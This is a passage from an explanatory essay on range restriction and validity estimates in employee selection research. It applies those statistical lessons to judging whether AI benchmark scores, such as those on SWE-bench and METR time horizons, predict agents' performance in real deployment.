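| Empirically keyed biodata | .35 | .38 | .09 | .26 |
| Work-sample tests | .54 | .33 | .09 | .21 |
| Mental ability tests | .51 | .31 | .14 | .13 |
| Integrity tests | .41 | .31 | .20 | .05 |
| Assessment centres | .37 | .29 | .09 | .17 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | .16 | −.01 |
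| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | .11 | −.07 |

In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme. Biodata are an applicant's answers to a questionnaire about their past. They are "empirically keyed" if the scoring credits answers that went with good performance in an earlier group of workers. An assessment centre is a series of exercises, such as group discussions, in which trained observers rate the applicants.

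The standard deviation in the table is an estimate of how much a method's validity varies between settings, after allowing for chance differences between studies. The lower 80% credibility value is the bottom of the range that should contain the middle 80% of those validities. For work samples it is .21, so their validity should be higher than that in about nine settings out of ten.

Work samples rank fourth by average validity, but their validity varies less than that of structured interviews. Work samples rank above interviews on the lower credibility value, .21 to .18. An employer who can't run her own validity study might reasonably prefer the method that is less likely to have very low validity. The gap of .02 between work samples and mental ability tests is too small to matter much, especially as ability tests are far cheaper.

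Biodata do well on both measures, but Hunter and Hunter warn that a scoring key can go out of date. They cite a 1967 review of studies that followed the same keys over time, in which the average correlation fell from .66 to .52, .36 and finally .07. They estimate that an employer needs 400 to 1,000 workers to build a key and more large samples about every three years to check it.

### Why range restriction does not explain the fall

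Sackett and colleagues wrote their paper to argue that psychologists had corrected too heavily for range restriction, and they report that most leading estimates fell by .10 to .20. A reader who sees .54 and .33 side by side in their table could easily conclude that the work-sample estimate fell for that reason.

The estimate fell because Sackett and colleagues replaced Asher and Sciarrino's evidence with the cleaner and more recent evidence in Roth and colleagues' review. Removing a correction for range restriction can't have caused the fall, because neither figure included one. Schmidt and Hunter state in a note under their table that the correction was not possible for the .54. Sackett and colleagues did not apply one to the .33, and neither had Roth and colleagues, since nearly all the studies were concurrent. By contrast, the estimate for mental ability tests fell from .51 to .31 mainly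 because Sackett and colleagues rejected an earlier correction for range restriction.

The cause of the drop matters because researchers still disagree about range restriction. If the critics of Sackett and colleagues are right, the estimate for mental ability tests could recover much of what it lost, but the estimate for work samples would not return to .54. It rose only to .36 when Sackett and colleagues tried an alternative analysis that assumed some range restriction.

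The 1998 ranking was also less fair than it looked, because it compared an adjusted figure with a partly adjusted one. Schmidt and Hunter had corrected the .51 for range restriction but not the .54. Roth and colleagues similarly note that their own result is hard to compare with those for other predictors, because so few studies report how restricted their samples were.

### The same mistakes with AI agents

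Research on whether benchmark scores predict agents' performance in deployment is much younger than research on work samples, and it could go wrong in the same ways.

An average validity for "benchmarks" would mix multiple-choice tests with agentic ones, much as Asher and Sciarrino mixed a law quiz with gearbox repair. Reviewers can avoid this by deciding which tests count before they collect studies. They should also publish the list of studies with the data from each. The .54 lasted for two decades partly because nobody could check it from Hunter and Hunter's paper.

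Researchers are likely to create extreme groups by accident. A researcher who needs more agents for a correlation may add some old, weak ones to the current leaders. But a company usually chooses from a shortlist of good agents whose scores are close together. Suppose that scores correlate with performance at .30 within the shortlist, and that scores in the study are twice as spread out. If the relationship between scores and performance is otherwise the same, the formula for extreme groups gives a correlation of .53 in the study. That figure is right for choosing among all the agents studied, but too high for the company's choice. Researchers could report the correlation among current leaders separately, although it would be imprecise with so few agents.

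Public benchmark scores can contaminate ratings of an agent's work. An engineer who knows that an agent tops a leaderboard may forgive its mistakes or blame them on her own instructions. METR guarded against this in its study of software patches by not telling the maintainers where each patch came from. But ordinary users generally know which agent they are rating and may have chosen it for its scores.

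Automated grading could cause contamination even when nobody has seen a leaderboard. If the same language model grades an agent's benchmark answers and its work in deployment, and that model favours long, confident answers, an agent that writes them will score well both times, whether or not its work is good. Roth and colleagues excluded studies in which one person had scored both the test and the job, and the same rule makes sense for models. Using a second model as the grader may not be enough, because it could have the same bias. At least some of the deployed work therefore needs human reviewers who don't know the benchmark scores.

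## Range restriction and the dispute over correcting for it

The validity estimate for mental ability tests, unlike the one for work samples, fell mainly because Sackett and colleagues rejected a correction for range restriction. At the old estimate of .51, the higher scorer of two random applicants is the better performer about 67% of the time, and at the new estimate of .31, about 60% of the time. Psychologists still disagree about which estimate is more accurate, largely because hardly anyone recorded how widely applicants' scores varied.

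### Why the correlation shrinks

Suppose an employer tests 100 applicants and hires the 50 with the highest scores. A year later she can compare scores with job performance only for those 50. The link between scores and performance hasn't changed, but without the low scorers, differences in score account for less of the variation in performance, so the correlation is lower. Dropping the middle third of the applicants instead would raise the correlation.

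This is direct range restriction, because the employer selected on the test itself. Let R be the correlation among all applicants, r the correlation among those hired, and u the standard deviation of scores among those hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. Then

r = Ru / √(1 + R²(u² − 1))

If test scores follow a bell curve, hiring the top-scoring half of applicants gives a u (the standard deviation of scores among hires divided by that among applicants) of .60. A test that correlates .60 with job performance among applicants then correlates only .41 among hires. Hiring the top tenth gives a u of .41, and the correlation drops to .29. A researcher who saw only the .29 would greatly underestimate how well the test predicts performance among applicants.

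To work backwards from r to R, researchers use the U ratio, which is 1/u:

R = Ur / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

With an r of .41 and a U of 1.67, the formula gives the original .60. It assumes that the relationship between scores and performance is a straight line with the same scatter all along it, including in the range where the employer hired nobody.

Correction also can't restore the information lost with the rejected applicants. Suppose the .29 comes from 70 workers. Its 95% confidence interval is about .06 to .49, and correcting both ends gives .14 to .81. The corrected estimate is right on average but leaves this particular test's validity very uncertain. Companies that deploy only the top scorers on a benchmark create the same problem for anyone studying AI agents (see "Which agents and tasks are missing from the data").

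### When the employer selected on something else

In a concurrent study, workers take the new test after the employer has hired them by other means, such as an interview, references or an older test. If people who do well on those also tend to score well on the new test, the workers' scores will still vary less than applicants' scores would have. Psychologists call this indirect range restriction.

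How much the scores narrow depends on c, the correlation between the test and whatever the employer selected on. If selection narrows the spread of the hiring measure by a factor v, the spread of test scores narrows by

u = √(1 − c²(1 − v²))

Hiring the top 30% gives a v of about .52. With a c of .50, u is then .90, so the standard deviation of test scores falls by only a tenth. Sackett and colleagues calculated u for many such combinations. The table gives some of their results for a test without measurement error.

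| What the employer selected on | Hires 50% | Hires 30% | Hires 10% | Hires 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test itself | .60 | .52 | .41 | .37 |
| A measure correlating .90 with the test | .69 | .63 | .56 | .55 |
| A measure correlating .70 | .83 | .80 | .76 | .76 |
| A measure correlating .50 | .92 | .90 | .89 | .89 |
| A measure correlating .30 | .97 | .97 | .96 | .96 |

Measurement error in the test weakens the effect further. If the test has a reliability of .80, the .90 in the fourth row becomes .92.

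### How meta-analysts came to overcorrect

To correct a study for range restriction, a researcher needs the spread of scores among applicants and the spread among the people hired. Validity studies usually report only the spread among those hired. Researchers pooling many studies have therefore tended to compute U from the few that report both and apply the average to all of them. That would work if those few were a random sample of all the studies.

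Sackett and colleagues argue that the U ratios don't represent most studies. Only a study that tested applicants can report how widely applicants' scores varied, so the U ratios come from predictive studies. In many of those, the employer used the test to decide whom to hire, which can restrict scores severely. But most studies are concurrent. Restriction in a concurrent study is only indirect, and it is severe only if the employer's earlier selection method correlated very highly with the new test. Different methods seldom correlate that highly. The highest correlations with mental ability they found were about .50, for biodata and assessment centres, and the correlation for structured interviews was .30. They conclude that a typical concurrent study needs a correction of between zero and about 10%. Meta-analysts had been applying the much larger correction that suits a predictive study.

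A 2003 meta-analysis of ability tests in Europe took an average U of 1.61 from 20 of its 120 studies. Correcting for noise in the performance measures and then for range restriction raised the validity from .29 to .62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees.

Sackett and colleagues found five ways in which researchers had estimated U, and objected to something in each.

| Source of the U ratio | Example | Objection |
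|---|---|---|
| The few studies that report it | For integrity tests, 79 predictive studies supplied a U of 1.23 for all 655 studies | 76% of the 655 were concurrent |
| The hiring rate | US colleges made offers to 62% of applicants, which implies a U of 1.54 for the SAT admission test, but the measured U was 1.2 | Selection rarely rests on one test, and some people decline offers |
| Workers pooled across many jobs | An analysis of a US government ability test arrived at a U of 1.5 | Workers in all jobs together may vary more than applicants for one job |
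| A test publisher's norms | A review of personality tests arrived at a U of 1.10 | The norm group may not resemble the applicants |
| An assumed distribution | A review of interviews assumed that employers in concurrent studies had hired 5% of applicants | No data supported the assumption |

Publishers' norms can be a reasonable substitute if someone checks them against real applicants, as Sackett and colleagues themselves suggest. The last method is much harder to defend. The review of interviews assumed a 5% hiring rate for studies without data, while the U ratio it used for its predictive studies implied a rate of about 50%. A review of job-knowledge tests borrowed its distribution from an earlier paper that had made one up to illustrate the arithmetic.

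Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no trustworthy value for U, an approach they call conservative estimation. If restriction in concurrent studies is usually slight, leaving it uncorrected produces a small underestimate, which they prefer to a large overestimate.

### The mental ability estimate, from .28 to .51 and back to .31

The .51 came from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests that US employment offices used to match jobseekers with jobs. The US Employment Service ran more than 700 validity studies of it. Employers in these studies either had already hired the workers or never saw their scores, so any range restriction had to be indirect.

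John Hunter analysed the 515 earlier studies in 1983. In jobs of medium complexity, ability scores had an average observed correlation of .28 with job performance. Correcting for noise in supervisors' ratings raised it to .36. To correct for range restriction, Hunter also needed the spread of scores among applicants. Nobody had recorded it, so he used the spread among workers pooled from all the jobs. Workers in a single job had, on average, a standard deviation only .67 times as large as the pool's (U = 1.5). Correcting for this difference raised the correlation from .36 to .51, the figure that Schmidt and Hunter made famous in 1998.

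Sackett and colleagues kept the correction for noisy ratings and dropped the one for range restriction. They also included jobs of every complexity, as reviews of other selection methods do. This gave .32 for the earlier GATB studies and .27 for 264 later ones. Two European meta-analyses gave .40 and .28. The average of the four, weighted by sample size, is .31. Dropping the range restriction correction accounts for .15 of the fall from .51, and using a wider set of jobs and studies accounts for .05.

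An earlier paper had reached the opposite conclusion from the same GATB data. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, argued that psychologists had been correcting too little. When an employer selects on something other than the test, she narrows the range of real ability among her workers, but she can't narrow the random error in a test they have yet to take. Error then makes up a larger share of the remaining differences in scores, so u understates how much real ability has narrowed. If the test's reliability among applicants is q, the narrowing of real ability is

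√((u² − (1 − q)) / q)

For the GATB, which has a reliability of .81, this lowers u from .67 to .56. Hunter and colleagues corrected for that larger restriction and assumed noisier ratings than Sackett and colleagues later did. They estimated a validity of .66 for jobs of medium complexity.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether .67 is right. By Hunter and colleagues' own arithmetic, if employers hired 10% of applicants, .67 requires that their overall judgement of an applicant correlated .91 with the applicant's real ability. The GATB's scores correlated only .90 with real ability (the square root of .81), so employers using interviews, application forms and the like would have had to judge ability as accurately as a set of tests built to measure it. Even if they hired only 1% of applicants, the correlation would have to be .87.

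Sackett and colleagues find this implausible for hundreds of employers at once. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend the old estimate but concede that nobody has a solid explanation for the .67. They found that most jobs in the GATB studies were entry-level and that only 4% of the studies involved jobs requiring a degree. They also doubt that people sorted themselves into jobs by ability, because people judge their own ability poorly.

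They argue that Hunter used the right comparison group because employment offices used the GATB to advise people who might go into almost any job, so the relevant "applicants" were the whole workforce. That is a fair argument for career guidance, but an employer choosing among applicants for one job needs the spread of scores among those applicants. If their scores vary less than the workforce's, Hunter's correction overstates how useful the test would be to that employer.

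### The case for correcting concurrent studies

The critics' broader case doesn't depend on the .67. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute the claim that range restriction is usually slight in concurrent studies. They argue that a correlation as high as .90 between the test and the employer's basis for hiring is not implausible, and that hiring rates of 30% or lower are not extreme.

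Their point about correlations has some merit, because the .50 that Sackett and colleagues treat as a practical ceiling applies to single methods, and employers often combine several. Suppose an employer adds up an interview, a knowledge test and a biodata score, each correlating .50 with mental ability and .25 with the other two. The total correlates .71 with ability, even without an ability test. If the employer hires 30% of applicants, u is about .80, compared with .90 for a single method correlating .50. A correlation of .71 is well below .90, but it restricts the range enough to be worth correcting.

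Oh and his co-authors also argue that Sackett and colleagues underestimated how much range restriction lowers observed correlations, because they estimated its effect with Case IV, a method that Hunter and colleagues introduced for indirect restriction. Case IV assumes that the basis for hiring is related to job performance only through what the new test measures. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that it generally corrects too little when this assumption is false.

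The ratio u compares the standard deviation of test scores among the people hired with that among all applicants. A correction based on u alone assumes that hiring decisions are related to performance only through what the test measures, which is often false. An interviewer may notice that an applicant is conscientious, which helps at work but isn't measured by an ability test. Suppose an ability test has a validity of .31 among applicants, an interview has a validity of .42, and the two correlate .30. If an employer hires the top 30% on the interview alone, the spread of ability scores barely changes (u is .97), yet the correlation between ability and performance among the people hired falls to .24. This happens because applicants with low ability scores got the job only if they impressed the interviewer in other ways, and those other strengths partly make up for their lower ability. A correction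 based on u alone would raise the .24 only slightly. A u close to 1 is therefore weaker evidence that the observed correlation is accurate than it sometimes seems in the dispute.

Selection also continues after hiring. Employers dismiss some of their weakest workers and promote some of their strongest, and either can narrow the group that a concurrent study tests.

In *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) accuse Sackett and colleagues of "dichotomous thinking" for correcting predictive studies but not concurrent ones, regardless of the test. They report that u averages around .70 for ability tests and around .90 for personality tests, so a single rule can't suit both. They also expect more studies in which an employer tries a new version of a test already in use, such as a game in place of a written ability test. Restriction would be severe in these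 studies because the two versions would correlate highly.

Their most important argument is that leaving a concurrent study's correlation uncorrected is also an assumption. Such a study has no applicants, so it has no data on how much applicants' scores varied, but its scores may still be restricted. Making no correction assumes that u is exactly 1 in every such study, which errs in a known direction. Oh and colleagues would instead take the variation in a test's national norms and reduce it by an appropriate amount. One estimate of that amount comes from a 1994 study that Sackett co-wrote, which found that scores among applicants for a single job vary about 10% less than scores in the national workforce.

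The critics also offer a more direct test. If range restriction were much greater in predictive studies than in concurrent ones, predictive studies should show lower correlations. Ones and Viswesvaran, two other critics, argue that ability tests have much the same observed validity in both kinds of study. Cucina and Hayes cite a large 1980 meta-analysis of clerical jobs in which the average correlation was .23 in predictive studies and .21 in concurrent ones.

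### The replies

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, deny that they oppose correction in general. They endorse it whenever a researcher knows u, or knows both how selective the employer was and how its hiring method correlated with the test. The 2022 paper partly supports this account. Its recommendation against correcting concurrent studies began with the words "Absent credible U ratios", and it did correct the predictive studies of interviews. A companion reply, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), accepts that some settings produce severe restriction but argues that they are too uncommon to make up most of the studies in a meta-analysis.

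The replies are more convincing on the comparison between predictive and concurrent studies. The important difference is whether the employer used the test in hiring, and many predictive studies test applicants or new workers without showing the employer their scores. Ones and Viswesvaran rely partly on GATB studies, in which no employer used the scores. Similar results from the two designs there suggest that the delay between test and rating makes little difference, but they aren't evidence about range restriction caused by using the test to hire. The 1980 meta-analysis also didn't separate studies by whether the employer had used the test.

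In their 1984 review, Schmitt and colleagues reported separate averages for predictive studies in which the employer had used the test and those in which it had not. The average correlation was .34 in concurrent studies, .30 in predictive studies where the test had not been used, and .26 where it had. Oh and colleagues quote the review's statement that concurrent and predictive designs gave roughly equal correlations, but in the same sentence Schmitt and colleagues wrote that both gave higher correlations than studies in which the employer had used the test. This supports Sackett and colleagues on the direction of the difference, but not on its size. Direct restriction with a u of about .86 would be enough to lower a correlation from .30 to .26, whereas meta-analysts often used values near .60, which imply far more restriction.

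The critics had also pointed out that even predictive studies seldom involve selection on one test alone. Sackett and colleagues agree, but note that a test which forms part of the employer's selection battery necessarily correlates with the total. If a battery has k equally weighted tests that correlate ρ with one another, each test correlates with the total at

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

With a ρ of .25, this correlation is .79 for two tests and .66 for four. Correlations that high are routine when the employer used the test in hiring and less likely otherwise. The formula therefore explains why restriction should usually be worse in studies where the test was used, though it doesn't rule out the case described above, in which several other measures all draw on ability.

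Cucina and Hayes point out that Hunter's disputed correction gives the GATB a validity of .56 for predicting success in training, very close to the .55 from a study of 26,097 trainees in ten Navy schools that used a different correction. If Hunter's correction is wrong, this agreement needs explaining. Sackett and colleagues reply that the military had chosen its trainees partly by their ability scores, so a large correction makes sense there. When they applied Hunter's pooling method to the newer GATB studies of training, they found no range restriction.

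### What the newer figures do to the estimate

Sackett and colleagues applied Hunter's method to the raw data from the later GATB studies of job performance, which cover about as many people as his. They reduced the pooled spread by 10% to allow for applicants being more alike than the workforce. The estimated spread among applicants was then only 6% larger than among workers, compared with 50% in Hunter's estimate. They also cite a reanalysis of the technical reports behind Hunter's figure. It put u (the spread among workers divided by the spread among applicants) at .77, which becomes .86 with the same 10% reduction.

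The two sides are closer here than their language suggests. Sackett and colleagues estimate the missing spread from a broad population and adjust it downwards, much as Oh and colleagues recommend. Anyone willing to use an estimate of u in an argument can also use it in a correction.

These corrections raise the overall estimate modestly, from .31 to about .35, with the two European meta-analyses left as they are. By Hunter and colleagues' method for indirect restriction, a u of .86 raises the estimate for the earlier GATB studies from .32 to about .39, whereas Hunter's u of .67 would raise it to .57. The 6% difference raises the estimate for the later studies from .27 to about .29.

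The .35 is close to the result of a check in the 2022 paper. Sackett and colleagues recalculated their estimates under the most restriction they thought plausible on average, which was a correlation of .50 between the hiring method and the test, with 5% of applicants hired. The estimate for mental ability rose to .34, or to .36 if they also assumed noisier ratings. The .35 and the check both rely on the Case IV method, so both could be somewhat low. Even so, restriction would have to be much greater than anyone has found in the newer data to bring the estimate back to .51.

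The old data may also be a poor guide to present-day hiring. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 validity coefficients from four periods of data on two ability tests, the GATB and the Wonderlic. They found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in ability, and they attribute this to rising education. Employers who ask for a degree screen out many lower scorers before anyone applies. As a result, they report, corrections for range restriction are now minimal in about 75% of cases. Validity has also dropped sharply, both with and without correction. At the extremes, ability accounted for 42.3% of the variance in performance in the old corrected figures and 2.6% in contemporary ones (correlations of about .65 and .16).

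If this is right, the critics' proposal to use national norms needs a more recent adjustment than the 10% from 1994. Ability could also matter a great deal at work even if tests of it have low validity among today's applicants, because educational requirements have already done much of the sorting by ability. Steel and Fariborzi nevertheless consider those requirements a very inefficient way to measure ability.

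### Comparing incumbents with applicants directly

The cleanest way to find out whether concurrent studies need correcting is to give incumbents and applicants the same test, without using it to select anyone, and compare how strongly scores correlate with performance in each group. Fine (2025) did this at two large financial institutions, with samples of 2,942 and 2,880. Performance was measured the same way for both groups, and the applicants' scores were not restricted. The correlations did not differ significantly, even though some applicants had apparently tried to make a good impression. Correcting the incumbents' correlations for range restriction would probably have overestimated the test's validity among applicants.

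This is the result Sackett and colleagues would predict, but it comes from one assessment, and Fine sampled consumers, not employees. How far incumbents differ from applicants depends on how the organization chose them, so a firm that hired its staff using a similar ability test could well get a different answer. To settle the argument about the .31, someone would need to repeat the comparison across many employers, using ability tests and job performance.

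The critics have not changed their position. In September 2025, six of them, including Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which affirms the evidence for using such tests in hiring and admissions.

### A disagreement about u

Both camps accept the formulas. They agree that strong selection can hide a good test's validity, and that a researcher who knows u should correct for it. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, goes further than either and calls the use of corrected validities in selection "a dubious practice". Sackett and colleagues answer that an employer wants to know how well a test will work among her applicants, and a correlation among people she has already chosen doesn't measure that.

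The two camps disagree about what value to use in the correction formula when nobody recorded the applicants' scores. Sackett and colleagues use 1 and accept that the result is probably a little low. Their critics prefer an estimate from other studies or from norms, even though it may not fit the study being corrected. The evidence is against Hunter's .67, but it doesn't support a value of exactly 1 either, and for most of the old studies the true value can't be recovered.

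Reviewers can at least publish the estimate with and without a plausible correction, as Sackett and colleagues did in their check. Oh and colleagues propose a large public collection of applicant data for researchers to share. A simpler remedy for an employer running her own study is to keep the scores of the applicants she rejects.

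## Which agents and tasks are missing from the data

An employer who keeps the scores of rejected applicants knows who is missing from her validity study. It is harder to find out which AI agents and tasks are missing from the data. Developers discard versions of their models that outsiders never see, and buyers ignore most released models. Users keep some tasks for themselves, and some people refuse to take part in studies. Each of these gaps can distort estimates of how well benchmarks predict performance in deployment, though not all in the same direction.

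### Models chosen by their scores

Before a release, a developer may compare several versions of a model on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* confirms that the company uses evaluation results to inform its deployment and safety decisions. Buyers then narrow the set of models further by considering only those near the top of a leaderboard.

Both steps can cause direct range restriction, the severe kind, because they select on the same score whose validity a researcher later wants to estimate. In most concurrent studies of employees, the restriction is only indirect.

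Suppose several developers each train ten versions of a model. Across all the versions, benchmark scores follow a bell curve and correlate .60 with performance in deployment. If each developer releases its highest scorer, the standard deviation of scores among the released models is .59 of that among all the versions, and the correlation falls to .40. If each developer instead releases the version that ranks highest on another quality, one that correlates .50 with benchmark scores, the standard deviation falls only to .91 of its original value and the correlation to about .57. This second result assumes that the other quality affects performance only through what the benchmark measures.

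Real releases probably fall between these cases, since developers also care about cost, speed and safety. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gives any one benchmark. A developer who is unhappy with a score can also train the model further, which changes the candidate instead of rejecting it.

Employers can't observe how rejected applicants would have done the job. Researchers can, however, give real work to a low-scoring agent, unless it is a version that its developer never released.

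### Scores near the ceiling

Even when every candidate is in the data, the test may be too easy to separate them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) calls this benchmark saturation and gives MMLU as an example, because leading models now routinely score above 90% on it.

When agents score near the maximum on a benchmark, their scores differ less than they would on a harder one. If one agent's odds of solving a task are 1.7 times another's, the two might score 63% and 50% on a moderately difficult benchmark but 97% and 95% on an easy one. If each benchmark has 500 tasks and the two agents' results are independent, the 13-point gap is about 4.2 times its standard error. The 2-point gap is only 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. When chance accounts for most of the differences between agents' scores, those scores can't correlate strongly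 with any other measure.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark may also be well below 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and the engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix fails unless the agent happens to choose the same name.

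That makes about 82 flawed tasks out of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, an agent without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the leading agents were already close to that score. The true ceiling may be higher. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but an earlier Epoch estimate put the share of erroneous tasks at 5% to 10%.

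Some models had information about the tasks that wasn't in the descriptions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. All the models that OpenAI probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Differences between scores near the ceiling may therefore mainly reflect how many of the answers each model saw in training, rather than skill or random noise.

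OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. It could pass them because some have tests that check too little and accept an incomplete fix. Scores on the successor, SWE-Bench Pro V2, are also already bunched near the top.

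Measuring difficulty in hours doesn't avoid the problem. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR's tasks were nearly saturated and few were very long. By November, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

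Corrections for range restriction can't recover differences between agents that the test didn't measure. Only harder tasks can reveal those differences, and such tasks may be less like ordinary work.

### Pooling old and new models

A researcher who can't tell the leading models apart may add older, weaker ones. This causes the opposite error, because the wider range of scores raises the correlation. As with the company's shortlist described earlier, a correlation of .30 within one generation of models becomes about .53 if the pooled scores are twice as spread out.

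A buyer choosing between two current models needs the correlation of .30. At that correlation, the higher scorer has about a 60% chance of being the better performer, while .53 would lead her to expect 68%. A forecaster wants to know whether future models with much higher scores will also do better work, so she needs the correlation across generations, and .53 is closer to that. She would learn even more from the slope, which is how many extra real tasks an agent completes for each extra ten points on the benchmark.

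The step from .30 to .53 assumes that one straight line relates scores to performance in every generation, with the same scatter around it. That may well be false, because newer models tend to have better harnesses and more experienced users. Scores and performance can therefore rise together over the years even if scores don't predict performance among models of the same age.

In an extreme case, scores are unrelated to performance within each generation, but the generations' average scores and average performance are perfectly correlated. Suppose that pooling the generations doubles the standard deviation of scores, so three quarters of the variance in scores lies between generations, and that the same is true of the variance in performance. The pooled correlation is then .75. A researcher who used the range restriction formula to estimate the correlation within a single generation would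 get .49, when the true figure is zero.

A safer method is to correlate models' scores with their performance after subtracting each generation's average from both. The harness also has to stay the same across generations. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, models' performance improved significantly. Epoch retested key models and now shows only the newer results by default. Anyone who combined the old and new scores would have mistaken part of the harness's improvement for progress in the models.

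Whether the line is straight also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. A relationship that looks straight when plotted against the percentage of tasks solved may curve when plotted against time horizon. Rank correlations avoid this problem, but they still depend on which models are in the pool.

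*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) pools results for 745 agents on 30 benchmarks, one of the largest such collections so far. It computes a capability score from these data, and the resulting rankings correlate .84 with those of an index from Epoch AI. This agreement is strong, but both rankings summarize benchmark results, and neither measures performance in deployment. Because the pool is broad, the correlation is also little evidence that the two would rank this month's leading agents in the same order. The tasks vary in difficulty too. Agents have largely saturated the benchmarks for calling software functions, while office workflows remain the hardest group.

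### Tasks that users keep for themselves

Records of real use don't fully solve these problems, because they cover only the tasks that people chose to give an agent, and those are mostly tasks people expected it to do well.

METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce each successful result without AI. Dividing this by the time the staff actually spent gave savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these as a soft upper bound on the real productivity gain, partly because the transcripts leave out work people did without the agent. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done that day. A high success rate in the transcripts also can't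 show how the agent would have done on tasks nobody gave it.

Users can also reverse a ranking through their choice of which tasks to give each agent. Suppose that agent A completes 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while agent B completes 80% and 20%. Users trust A more, so half of the tasks they give A are hard, compared with a tenth of those they give B. A then succeeds on 70% of its tasks and B on 74%, so a benchmark that correctly ranked A first would appear to have failed. Giving both agents the same tasks, or assigning tasks to them at random, avoids this problem.

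Having an agent also changes what people decide to work on. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and code changes. Before AI, a document takes her one hour and a code change five. With AI, each takes one hour, so she writes many more code changes. A researcher who times the tasks she used to do will find that AI has raised her productivity by 67%, but one who times the tasks she does now will find an increase of 200%. The value of her output, by a simple formula that rewards a balance of documents and code changes, has risen by 124%, though the agent's ability is the same in all three calculations. METR expects timing the old tasks to understate the gain in value, and timing the new ones to overstate it, as long as people choose their tasks sensibly and know how much AI helps with each.

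### METR's experiments with developers

METR's two experiments on software developers show how both tasks and people can be missing from the data. The experiments measured how long developers took with and without AI, not how often an agent succeeded alone, so they are not validity studies. But a validity study that relied on such data would have the same gaps.

The earlier experiment ran from February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor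 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Random assignment makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but it can't make either group typical of developers' work. Becker and colleagues noted at the time that their tasks were smaller than usual and perhaps better defined, because they had asked developers to break up any that would take more than two hours. They also noted that people who relied heavily on AI might have declined to join, because they would lose it for half of their tasks. One participant said after the study that losing AI in this way would probably keep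 him out of future studies.

That reluctance had become common by the follow-up, which began in August 2025. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of them from the original experiment. The table shows the change in time per task when developers could use AI.

| Group | Estimated change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
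| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR doesn't take the results at face value, though they suggest that AI had gone from slowing developers down to perhaps speeding them up a little. When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

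METR expects these gaps to make the speedup look too small, because the missing tasks are the ones on which AI would have saved the most time. Suppose AI saves a developer 5% of the time on half of her tasks and 50% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long without it. Her average saving is 27.5%. If she withholds half of the 50% tasks from the experiment, the measured saving falls to 20%, and if she withholds all of them it falls to 5%. An experiment that loses the developers who gain most from AI will also underestimate the average gain.

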